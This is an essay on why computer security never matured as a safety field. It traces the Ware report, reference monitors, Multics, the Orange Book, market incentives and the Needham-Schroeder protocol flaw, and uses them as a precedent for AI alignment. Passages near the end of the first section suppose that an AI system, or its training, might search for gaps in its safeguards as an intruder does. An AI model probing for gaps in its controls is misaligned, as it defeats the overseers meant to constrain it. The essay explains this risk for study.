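# Computer security after fifty years: why it never matured, and what that implies for AI alignment

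## What was computer security meant to achieve, and what counts as a mature safety field?

Computer security is the branch of engineering that tries to stop people from reading, changing or blocking information in a computer without permission. Research on it began around 1970, in studies for the American military, and fifty years later intruders still routinely get into computers that competent people run. Fields that guard against wind, floods and metal fatigue have a better record. A bridge or building that follows the building code rarely falls, and engineers can estimate how rarely. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* lists the target failure rates in the 2010 American standard for loads on buildings, which range from 3 in 100,000 a year, where a failure does little harm, to 7 in 10 million a year for a sudden collapse that spreads.

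Nobody can quote a comparable figure for an office network. The trade outlet Techzine reported on a keynote by Bibi van den Berg, a professor of cybersecurity governance at Leiden University. Its report puts an organisation's chance of suffering a cyber incident at one in eight, but doesn't give a time period or define an incident. Van den Berg complained that computer scientists have known the principles of secure design since the 1970s, and the early documents largely support that claim.

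### How sharing a computer created the problem

Early computers ran jobs in batches, and security meant a locked room. One job usually finished before the next began, and in between the staff could erase the memory or carry the tapes to a safe. Time-sharing ended that arrangement by switching one computer among many users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. The users sit at terminals that may be miles away. Their data are all in the machine at the same time, and only software and a few hardware circuits keep one user out of another's files.

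Willis Ware was a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon. His paper *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), presented at a conference that April, treated the military's worry about secrets and the civilian worry about privacy as one problem. That autumn the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force chaired by Ware. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is known in the field as the Ware report.

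The task force concluded that existing technology could give acceptable security in a closed environment, where every user has a security clearance and works at a guarded console over protected lines, but not in an open one, where uncleared users work at unguarded consoles over ordinary lines. Almost every computer on the internet today works in what the task force would have called an open environment.

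Part of the reason was that operating systems, the programs that run a computer and share it among users, were already too large for anyone to test under every condition. The task force thought the most serious software risk was a loophole that no designer had foreseen, and it recognized that an attacker might deliberately search for one. It also asked for research into predicting the probability of failure, but conceded that nobody could yet quantify the risk of a given system or of the paper methods that computers were replacing.

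The field's basic terms describe that search for loopholes. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system break its security rules, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. In one of the Defense Science Board's examples, every file has a four-digit access code, so a user can guess four digits and read whatever file opens. The short code is the vulnerability and the guessing is the exploit. A *patch* is a change to software that removes a known vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a patch. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures is a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and each entry is called a *CVE*.

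### The malicious user and the reference monitor

Two years after the Ware report, Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for a US Air Force panel of specialists. The study focused on malicious users with legitimate accounts, whom locked rooms and guarded communication lines do nothing to stop. Commercial designers had assumed a benign setting, so they built controls to contain accidents. A hostile programmer could use the operating system itself to defeat those controls.

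The panel's evidence was that "tiger teams", groups whom an owner asks to attack a system in order to test it, had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson still put little trust in them, because a team that gets in may miss other flaws, and failing to get in doesn't show that the system is secure. He also expected little from adding protection to a finished product. He thought the designer had to begin by defining the threats, which practitioners now do in a *threat model*, a statement of what they assume an adversary wants, knows and can do. The designer would then write a formal model of a system that resists those threats, and show at each stage of construction that the real system still matched the model.

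The central component of the model was the *reference monitor*, a small, tamper-proof part of the system that checks every access against a table. Each row of the table is a subject, meaning a user or a program that acts for one. Each column is an object, such as a file, a printer or another program. The cell where they meet lists whether the subject may read, write to or run the object. When a program requests access to an object, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the request.

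Anderson set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- It runs on every access. Any program that may skip it becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for certifying it.

He then checked a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635, against them. It had a circuit that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which is a fair start on a reference monitor. But to read or print anything, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that circuit's check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and attackers had already broken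 it in several exercises. Anderson said that a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

The remedy was to gather the security functions into a *security kernel*, the software part of the monitor, and build the rest of the system around it. Anderson acknowledged that a reference monitor depends on a reliable procedure for identifying users, and that it assumes guarded premises, protected lines and hardware that works. Under those conditions he expected a system that people could certify, and one that might save 20 to 40 percent on Air Force computing that handled classified data. The plan made sense on paper, whatever became of the machines that engineers built to it.

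### What a secure system must never do

By 1975, computer security had settled on the goals that textbooks still use. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder drew on earlier specialists, including Anderson, to sort violations into three kinds. An intruder may read information, change it, or prevent authorized users from reaching it. The corresponding goals are now called *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*.

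All three goals are about what must not happen, and Saltzer and Schroeder saw that this makes them hard to achieve. A designer can run a payroll program to show that it prints the right cheques, but to show that nobody can misuse it, the designer must have anticipated every possible threat. In *Cyber Lessons, Learned and Unlearned*, Eugene Spafford, a security researcher at Purdue University, makes the same distinction by defining correctness as software doing what its makers specified and security as it doing nothing more.

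Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no method for building a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Some of the examples in the table are theirs, and others come from *Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012), which reviewed how the principles had fared.

| Principle | What the designer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective part small and simple | Reviewers can read a short access checker line by line |
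| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | Outsiders cannot enter a shop by its emergency exit |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | The system consults a file's list of authorised users at each request |
| Open design | Keep the keys secret and let anyone study the mechanism | The US National Security Agency protects classified data with a published cipher |
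| Separation of privilege | Require two keys that different people hold | A bank's safe-deposit box |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the rights the job needs | The Unix command "sudo" lends an administrator's rights for a single task |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery among users as possible | A new function goes into a library that each user may replace, outside the shared core |
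| Psychological acceptability | Make the safe way the easy way | A permissions screen shows plainly who can open a file |

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" called these principles warnings, not absolute rules, and designers have treated them that way. Smith judged in 2012 that simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer played a central part in practice, because the market pays for new features and a typical network spreads its checks over several machines. Spafford asked an audience whether Windows, Linux or Android follows the list, and commented that standard systems had never done complete mediation. This makes the principles hard to judge by results. If hardly any popular system has followed them, the long record of break-ins is little evidence of how well they would have worked.

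### Four tests of maturity

No official definition of a mature safety field exists. Four tests catch most of what people have in mind when they trust a bridge and distrust a computer:

1. Practitioners can predict how often things will fail.
2. Codes of practice work when people follow them.
3. Harm falls per unit of use, such as each crossing of a bridge or each year that a computer runs.
4. Failures leave knowledge that lasts.

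Structural engineering does best on prediction. The heart of a modern American design code is an inequality that a student can check:

Σ γᵢQᵢ < φR

Here each Qᵢ is a load, such as the weight of the building or of the people in it, and R is the nominal strength of the part that must carry the loads. The factors γᵢ usually increase the loads, and the factor φ reduces the strength. The committees that write the code choose these factors to meet a target reliability index, β, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the expected safety margin and failure. For a steel member under ordinary gravity loads, the target was about 3.0 over 50 years, which means a failure probability of about 0.0013 over that period, or on the order of 1 in 100,000 a year. Connections get a higher β, about 4, so that a beam should fail before its joints do.

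According to the National Academies, engineers chose the target of 3.0 by working out how reliable traditionally designed members already were, rather than deriving it from theory. Structures had become dependable through trial and error, and engineers later used probabilities to describe that reliability and make it more consistent. Computer security had no such body of good practice to measure when Ware's task force asked for failure probabilities.

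A collapse can reveal less than it seems to about whether the codes work when people follow them. In March 2024 a container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Under American rules, critical bridges designed since 1994 should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being brought down by a ship, but the Key Bridge was older, and nobody had assessed it for that risk. Its collapse is evidence that old bridges should not have been left out, but it is little evidence against the code itself.

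Bridge safety provides an example of lasting knowledge. In June 1983, a pin-and-hanger assembly on the Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut suddenly fractured. The section of bridge hanging from it fell, and several people died. Researchers then studied fatigue in steel connections, the national inspection programme adopted stricter procedures for bridges that a single fracture could bring down, and inspectors learned the results in their training. What the researchers and inspectors learned remains true because steel still fatigues the same way it did in 1983.

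The field's record is least clear on whether harm has fallen. State records imply between 87 and 222 bridge failures a year in the United States, with a best estimate of 128, and changes in design rules do not appear to have reduced the rate much. Water causes more than half of recorded failures, and collapses from water alone occur at a rate of about 1.5 per 10,000 bridges a year, well above the target failure rates for structural strength. Harm per crossing may have fallen as traffic grew, but failure counts don't measure that. Bridges can therefore still fail at a steady rate in a mature field, but engineers can estimate that rate and identify the main cause.

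Security researchers have trouble saying even that much about their own subject. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, note that progress in security can be harder to measure than in fields with visible performance figures, and they collect some bleak verdicts from insiders. Adi Shamir, accepting the Turing award for 2002, called security outside cryptography "a mess". A year earlier Roger Schell, who had managed Anderson's study in 1972 as an Air Force major, had complained of "pseudo-science and flying pigs". These opinions are more than twenty years old and no substitute for a failure rate, but they carry some weight because they come from people who helped set the field's aims.

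*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A very capable system can still fail at this by competently pursuing something else. People compare alignment with security because the goals of both are largely about what must never happen, in systems too complex to test under every condition. Security also faces an *adversary*, an agent or process that searches for inputs or actions that make a system fail and adapts to its defences, and alignment may face one too. *Natural hazards*, such as wind and metal fatigue, do not respond to defences. If alignment faces only natural hazards, structural engineering is the more hopeful precedent for how it might mature. But if something in an AI system's training, or the system itself, searches for gaps as an intruder does, the closer precedent is computer security in the fifty years since the Ware report.

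## Were secure systems impossible to build, or possible and not bought?

One explanation for computer security's poor record is that intruders are clever. Another is that engineers learned in the 1970s how to build secure computers, but hardly anybody bought them. If the second is right, the years since the Ware report are evidence about markets more than about adversaries, and they are a weaker precedent for AI alignment.

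Van den Berg leans towards the view that secure systems were possible but not bought. In Techzine's account of her keynote, she blamed a Silicon Valley culture that prized speed, the money companies earn from add-ons such as virus scanners, and the complexity of connected systems that fall under different countries' laws. The first two are failures of will. The third is harder to describe that way, since no single company could fix it.

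### What two officers found in Multics

Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began to design in 1965, is a good test of the claim because security was one of its main goals from the start. By the early 1970s Honeywell was selling it, and the US Air Force wanted to use it at the Pentagon for Secret and Top Secret data on the same machine. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen its security, but Honeywell at first declined, saying that Multics was already secure enough. So two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, attacked the system to show that it wasn't. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report with a retrospective.

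"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" (1974) found Multics significantly better designed than its rivals, but also described successful break-ins. It judged the system good enough for a benign setting in which every user had at least a Secret clearance, but not for an open one.

Karger and Schell's most alarming result involved a *trap door*, a hidden way in that someone plants in a program. They planted one in the development copy of Multics at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon's machine. The trap door was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their report hinted that it existed, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an odd error came up during an audit at General Motors.

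They also pointed out that an attacker could hide a trap door in the compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. The compiler could then insert the trap door into the operating system and into every later version of itself. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, later built a working example and described it in his 1984 Turing Award paper.

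The officers proposed rebuilding Multics around a security kernel, as James Anderson's panel had recommended in 1972. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE started on it. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop. According to Karger and Schell, the work was going well, cost little by Pentagon standards and had support from users in all three services. Anderson's panel had estimated that the lack of such a system might be costing the Air Force alone $100 million a year. This is strong evidence for a failure of will, but it comes from two people whose project lost its funding, and because the kernel was unfinished, we can't tell whether it would have resisted attack.

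Multics does show that designers knew how to prevent one very common kind of flaw. A *buffer overflow* occurs when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than the stretch can hold. The surplus overwrites whatever lies next to it, and an attacker who chooses the surplus carefully can make the computer run instructions of the attacker's own. Multics had several defences against this:

- Its programming language, PL/I, gave every string of text a maximum length and cut off the excess. In C, the language of Unix, a string simply runs on until the program meets a zero.
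- The hardware refused to run anything stored as data.
- A program that ran past the end of its segment of memory caused an error and did not reach the next segment.
- The stack, where a program keeps track of which instruction to return to, grew in the direction that made an overflow spill into unused space.

Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics' security problems, while in 2002 they were among the most common ways to break into other systems. Shapiro's *Extracting the Lessons of Multics* describes a keynote by Earl Boebert, an important participant in the Multics project, on how little the field had learned from it in forty years.

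Part of the reason is that the industry's next systems started with little protection. Marvin Schaefer, who worked on computer security for the Pentagon, recounts in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that after Bell Labs left the Multics project, it built a stripped-down laboratory system that became Unix. The system had no access controls on files at first because nobody in the laboratory saw a need for them. Makers of small computers similarly reasoned that a machine with a single user needed little protection, but the internet later connected those machines to everyone else's.

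### The Orange Book

The Pentagon next tried grading products, so that buyers could ask for a known level of security. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its August 1983 cover, became a Defense Department standard in 1985. It had seven classes, and each included the requirements of the one below.

| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the class for products that met no higher one |
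| C1 | Users log in and can keep others out of their files |
| C2 | The system records who did what |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels even against a file's owner |
| B2 | Designers write a formal model of the security rules, structure the system to fit it and search for hidden channels |
| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, with a proof that it obeys the model |

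The hidden channels in class B2, called *covert channels*, leak information through something that nobody meant to carry it. For example, a program that can read secrets but cannot send messages might keep the disk busy for one second to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0.

A1 required almost no new functions beyond B3. It required much stronger evidence that the existing ones worked, and that evidence also had to cover how the maker built and delivered the product. To guard against the compiler trap door, for example, makers had to build each new version from source code with a compiler they kept under strict control.

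Only a handful of products ever reached A1. Evaluation was slow even for a strong candidate at a lower level. The Orange Book used the improved Multics as its main worked example in defining B2, yet Multics received its B2 rating only in 1985, almost twelve years after the improvements were designed. The evaluation covered one release, MR11.0. Meanwhile, the market was moving to personal computers and networks. Bellovin (2007) remarked in *The Future of Internet Security* that the standard was meant for time-sharing systems of the 1970s.

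Compatibility was another obstacle. Most makers sold their security features as an optional extra, and many application programmers didn't know it existed, so their programs didn't work properly with it. Honeywell shipped its improvements to every Multics customer, so application programmers had to make their programs work with them. Karger and Schell thought this was why applications and security controls worked together better on Multics than on other systems. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* notes that each organisation still decided how to use the original system's privacy and security features.

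Strict rules could also make a computer miserable to use. Schaefer saw this at the Pentagon during the Vietnam War with an earlier system called ADEPT-50. It gave each new file the highest secrecy level of any file the user had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could open the new one. Suppose an officer opened a Secret file that Adams, Baker and Clark could read, then a Top Secret file that Clark and Davis could read. The officer's new notes became Top Secret, and of those four only Clark could open them. After the user opened a few more files, the list of people allowed to read a new file usually shrank to one, and some users could not reopen a file they had just closed.

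The ADEPT-50 rule worked as its designers intended, and users hated it for good reason. Engineers knew how to enforce a secrecy rule well before they could write one that people could work under, which counts against the simplest version of van den Berg's argument.

### A kernel that worked and never went on sale

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, provided the best test of whether a commercial company could build an A1 system. During the 1980s it developed a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine ran one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, VMS or Ultrix, so customers could keep using their existing programs.

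The design greatly reduced the part of the system that people had to trust. Even if an intruder exploited flaws in VMS to take over a virtual machine that held Secret data, they would still have to break the kernel underneath to reach a neighbouring machine with Top Secret data. Digital specified that kernel formally and tried to prove it correct. The engineers changed the VAX's built-in control code because some VAX instructions would have let a program bypass the kernel unnoticed. They also made the clocks that programs could read slightly inaccurate, to make it harder to signal secrets by timing.

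The kernel ran well enough for the engineers to do much of their own development work on it. But Digital cancelled it around 1990, before general sale, because the company didn't expect to sell enough copies.

Karger and Schell cite the VAX kernel as proof that a full commercial operating system could run on a base designed for A1 and remain compatible with existing software. They also cite GEMSOS, a kernel for ordinary x86 processors that received an A1 certificate and went on to manage security for private networks over the open internet. They are not independent sources, since Karger was the lead author of the main paper on the VAX kernel and Schell helped design GEMSOS. The VAX kernel never completed its evaluation, and GEMSOS was used in specialised equipment. No A1 system has spent years on millions of computers under attack by criminals, as Windows and Linux have.

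Still, these projects suggest that secure systems were possible to build. By 1990 engineers could build roughly what Anderson's panel had asked for in 1972. Vendors told Karger and Schell's generation that the market wouldn't pay for high security, but customers said nobody had offered them any. Most customers never saw such systems for sale, so they can't take all the blame for the systems' failure to spread.

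### Would a B2 system have stopped the Morris worm?

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The worm spread by guessing passwords and exploiting bugs in common network programs. One bug was a buffer overflow in a Unix service that listed logged-in users. The service accepted a line of text without checking its length, and the worm sent one that was too long.

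Steven Bellovin, a security researcher then at Bell Labs and later at Columbia University, reread the Orange Book after the worm and told a more senior colleague that nothing in it would have prevented the attack. The colleague said that a B2 system would have. When Bellovin asked how, the colleague replied that B2 requires a thorough search for bugs, and Bellovin recalls answering "Oh. . .".

Both had a point. Bellovin was looking for a rule that the worm would have broken, and the famous rules about secrecy labels do little against a program that spreads itself and steals nothing. His colleague was thinking of the work a maker must do to earn the rating. Multics, which had a B2 rating, was largely free of the kind of bug the worm used. But a search for bugs doesn't find them all, which is why the 1972 study gave little weight to tiger teams. Guessing passwords would probably have worked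 on a B2 system too, at least where users chose weak ones, because a guesser uses the login screen as its designers intended.

The overflow was already a known problem. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, said in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that programs should check, as they run, that every access to an array (a numbered list of items in memory) falls within the array's limits. He noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still hadn't learned this, and thought that any respectable branch of engineering would long ago have made the omission illegal. Van den Berg is right, at least about this flaw, that people already knew how to prevent it.

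### Who pays when a system fails

Economists have a standard explanation for why good products disappear from a market even when buyers want them. George Akerlof set it out in 1970 with the example of used cars, whose sellers know which ones are "lemons" while buyers don't. The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a secure program costs its maker $130 a copy and is worth $150 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $80 and is worth $100. If buyers can't tell them apart and expect half of the programs to be secure, they will pay at most the average value:

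½ × $150 + ½ × $100 = $125

That is less than the $130 the secure program costs, so its maker leaves the market. Buyers learn that only insecure programs remain and offer no more than $100. Everyone loses a trade worth $20 a copy, though nobody has behaved foolishly. This also explains how the vendors and the customers whom Karger and Schell quote could both be telling the truth. The Orange Book's ratings were meant to show buyers how secure a product was, but they came too slowly and covered too few products to change what most people bought.

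Ratings would not have helped with losses that fall on somebody else. A university whose computers caught the Morris worm spread it to other universities but did not pay for their repairs. Software makers have usually been even better protected from such losses, because their licences disclaim most responsibility for damage.

*Liability and Computer Security*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 study), examines who pays when a cash machine goes wrong. From 1992 he advised in court cases about "phantom withdrawals", which customers denied making. British banks insisted that their systems could not be at fault, so the customers must be lying, mistaken or careless. One bank had a policeman prosecuted for attempted deception after he complained about six withdrawals, and he was cleared only on appeal. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed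 withdrawal within 30 days unless it could prove an attempted fraud.

Ross Anderson found that British banks spent more than American banks on the equipment that protected customers' PINs, even though the American banks bore the losses. British banks bought tamper-resistant hardware, while most American banks used ordinary software. He concluded that the British banks wanted the hardware mainly as something to point to in court. American banks could gain only from actual security, and they lost an average of just $15,000 a year each to customers who made false claims. They put cameras on cash machines in risky areas such as New York and Los Angeles and didn't worry much about the rest.

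This supports the view that incentives shape security, but complicates the usual conclusion that liability would make companies buy more. Liability made American banks buy the security that reduced their own losses, which for many wasn't much. Some buyers who seem to have lacked the will to buy security may therefore have made a sensible decision because they had little to lose. Karger and Schell considered this possibility in 2002, when they listed reasons people might accept systems weaker than Multics. The systems might be better than they seemed, the attackers might be weaker, the information might be less valuable, or people might be unwilling or unable to see the need. They plainly believed the last explanation. The example of the American banks suggests that for some buyers the information was in fact less valuable. But a bank that counts only its own losses will still spend too little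 on security if its failures also hurt others.

Most of the cash-machine frauds in Ross Anderson's cases came from blunders in design and management that ordinary thieves stumbled upon. Near the University of Trondheim in Norway, a thief with stolen cards took 18,000 kroner from an account whose limits should have capped spending at 11,000, and the banks still maintained that their system was sound.

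### Software grows, and a bridge stays put

Even with better incentives, engineers would have to secure systems that keep growing. In 1973 the most privileged part of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes, which people at the time considered very large. Karger and Schell compared it with SELinux, the US National Security Agency's security additions to the Linux operating system. The SELinux module and its example policy came to about 1,767 kilobytes, more than two and a half times as much, not counting Linux itself. They call the figures inexact, but even a large error would leave the additions bigger than the most privileged part of Multics.

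Peter Neumann, who began publishing accounts of computer failures in 1976, wrote in *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks* (Communications of the ACM, 2008) that methods of prevention had improved somewhat, but that the complexity of systems, the world's dependence on them and the reach of the internet had grown faster. Bellovin had reached much the same view in 2007. If they are right, the field could have fallen behind even while learning a great deal.

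Frequent changes can make even a small system hard to secure. An engineer who checks a bridge can expect it to be nearly the same next year, apart from rust and heavier lorries. At the bank that had the policeman prosecuted, programmers changed the working code as often as twice a week, and the bank had no quality assurance department. An A1 proof applies to a particular design, so a maker who adds a feature has to redo some of the proof or give up the certificate, while a competitor without a certificate can release the feature without that work.

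Growth is partly a choice. Van den Berg asked why Microsoft Word needs macros, which are small programs inside documents. Few people use them, and attackers have long exploited them. But features win customers, and a company that left them out to make its product safer would be asking buyers to pay for a benefit they can't see. People knew how to secure a time-sharing machine that rarely changed, but declined to use that knowledge. For a networked product that gains features every few months, they also lacked the knowledge, because nobody had shown how to maintain the same level of assurance.

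### Bridges and aircraft needed the law too

These economic problems aren't unique to software. Travelers can't judge the welds on a bridge or the wiring of an aircraft, and the people who die in a crash aren't the ones who saved money on maintenance. Builders and airlines became dependable partly because governments stopped leaving safety to buyers. The American government began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots under a 1926 law. After the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, Congress ordered national standards for bridge inspection.

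Software also seems to improve when people care enough and spend enough money on it. Bellovin gave this as the reason that telephone switches and aircraft electronics, despite plenty of problems, have had a much better record than ordinary programs. However, his examples mostly concern reliability rather than security. Aircraft software has to survive faults and bad weather, but for most of its history few people were trying to break into it.

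Lawmakers were late to address the security of ordinary software. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a law making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress had not passed one when that administration left office. The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network.

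The first main duty applies from 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

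Those fines go to governments and do not compensate victims. A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If defective software injures someone or destroys their property or personal data, they will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent.

If weak incentives explain most of the gap between software and bridges, break-ins in Europe should become noticeably rarer in the years after the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect in 2027. The drop may be smaller, because the Act can't specify what an intruder will try in the way a building code can specify how strong a wind a tower must withstand. Instead, it forbids makers to ship products with known vulnerabilities and requires them to fix others as they are discovered.

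## What does an intelligent adversary change that a natural hazard does not?

A building code can specify how strong a wind a tower must withstand because the wind doesn't depend on the tower's design. An intruder, however, studies the design and chooses an attack to suit it. The title of Ross Anderson and Roger Needham's paper *Programming Satan's Computer* gave the field its favourite image for this difference.

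Most engineers, in their telling, program Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. The machine is more or less good, the program is probably fairly bad, and faults turn up by accident. Someone who writes software for a network that an enemy controls is programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, thought engineers already knew a good deal about withstanding Murphy, but wrote that withstanding Satan requires them to work out how a thing can be made to fail. Practitioners now call this habit the *security mindset*.

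Anderson and Needham supported their image with a good example, a procedure of only three messages that Needham had helped to invent.

### Seventeen years with a flaw in three messages

A *protocol* is an agreed sequence of messages. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several that let two people on a network confirm each other's identity. One of them uses *public-key encryption*, in which each user has a pair of keys. Anybody can lock a message with Alice's public key, but only Alice has the secret key that unlocks it. The protocol also uses *nonces*, random numbers that a user invents for a single conversation. If N_A is Alice's nonce and N_B is Bob's, the core of the protocol is:

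1. Alice sends Bob N_A and her name, locked with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends Alice N_A and N_B, locked with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends Bob N_B, locked with Bob's key.

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when N_A comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached Bob. Only Alice can decrypt the second, so when N_B comes back, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. Four other messages fetch the public keys from a server and are not relevant to what follows.

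Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could put a computer on every line and copy, alter, replay or forge messages. They called this view extreme, but the only safe one. They also warned that protocols like theirs were prone to "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation", and called for ways to verify the protocols.

Needham helped to supply one. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out rules for what each party may believe after each message. In ordinary language, two of the rules are:

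- If Bob believes that only he and Alice know a secret, and he receives an encrypted message containing it, he may believe that the message came from Alice.
- If he also believes that the message is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before this conversation, he may believe that Alice still stands by it.

Under these rules, Bob treats N_B as fresh because he has just generated it, and as a secret shared with Alice because he encrypted it with her key before sending it. When it comes back in the third message, he concludes that Alice is there, as the designers intended.

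The logic was useful. For example, it revealed an assumption in another of the 1978 protocols that Needham and Schroeder hadn't realised they were making. But Burrows and colleagues openly acknowledged that, while they allowed for hostile outsiders, they did not try to handle an untrustworthy participant.

Lowe (1995) examined that participant in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*. His intruder, here called Charlie, is a registered user with his own keys, and other users sometimes start conversations with him. The attack begins when Alice starts one.

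| Step | Who sends it | Contents | Key that locks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Charlie | N_A, "Alice" | Charlie's |
| 2 | Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob | N_A, "Alice" | Bob's |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | N_A, N_B | Alice's |
| 4 | Charlie to Alice | The message from step 3, unopened | Alice's |
| 5 | Alice to Charlie | N_B | Charlie's |
| 6 | Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob | N_B | Bob's |

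Charlie can't open the message he intercepts in step 3, so he forwards it to Alice, who can. She is expecting a reply from Charlie that contains N_A. Because this message does, she assumes N_B is Charlie's number and returns it to him, locked with a key he holds. Charlie passes N_B to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice, although she has never tried to contact him. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can then ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own, quoting both secret numbers as proof of identity. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing postal chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

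The protocol allows every message in the attack, and Alice and Bob follow their instructions perfectly. The rule about shared secrets is sound, but Bob wrongly believes that only he and Alice know N_B.

Lowe's repair has Bob add his own name to the second message, alongside N_A and N_B. At step 4, Alice then finds Bob's name in a message she expects to come from Charlie, and stops.

In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired version was safe. Soon afterwards, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, he described the protocol to a model checker, a program that works through every sequence of events that a small system allows. His model had one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who could do anything a real one might, short of guessing nonces or breaking the encryption. The checker found that Alice could be sure Bob had taken part but Bob couldn't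 be sure Alice had, and it produced the six-message attack. It found no attack on the repaired version, and Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on the small system. He also remarked that an incorrect proof of the original protocol had appeared in print, apparently meaning the 1989 analysis. His own proof assumed perfect encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) dropped that assumption and proved that the repaired protocol resists active attacks when built with standard, provably secure encryption.

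The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years. That may be partly because few people were looking, and Lowe reported no actual theft. But the protocol was famous, and specialists had studied it with a tool made for the purpose. The 1972 Air Force study had called for a reference monitor small enough to analyse and test completely, in the hope that people could then trust it. The protocol had only three messages, about as small as a security mechanism gets, but its small size alone didn't make it secure. Anderson and Needham thought smallness had even done harm, because designers often left out names to shorten the part they had to encrypt.

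Other protocols had flaws too. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco, who had pointed out a different weakness in the 1978 work, published their own public-key protocol. Twelve years passed before Martín Abadi noticed that Bob could decrypt Alice's signed message to him, re-encrypt it with Charlie's key and impersonate her to Charlie. Burrows proposed a two-message protocol in which a server puts a new timestamp on Alice's key and forwards it to Bob. It passed a check using the logic, but an intruder can send the server's message back as though Bob were now writing to Alice, get a newer timestamp, and repeat this to keep an old key valid indefinitely.

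Real thieves had meanwhile exploited a similar omission. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it when the bank's central computers were busy at night, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught the method to others. After at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity, the bank made every machine check with its central computers.

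### From the average input to the worst one

Random faults would have done little to expose Lowe's attack, because the attack requires opening a second conversation and relaying the right three messages in the right order, which noise doesn't do. A noisy line may garble a message, but the message then decrypts to nonsense and the conversation ends.

In general, suppose that input x arrives with probability p(x) and does harm L(x). Against a natural hazard, the engineer cares about the average harm:

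Σ p(x) L(x)

When an adversary chooses x, the engineer has to care about the largest L(x) among the inputs the adversary can find and send. The probabilities no longer matter because the inputs are no longer drawn at random.

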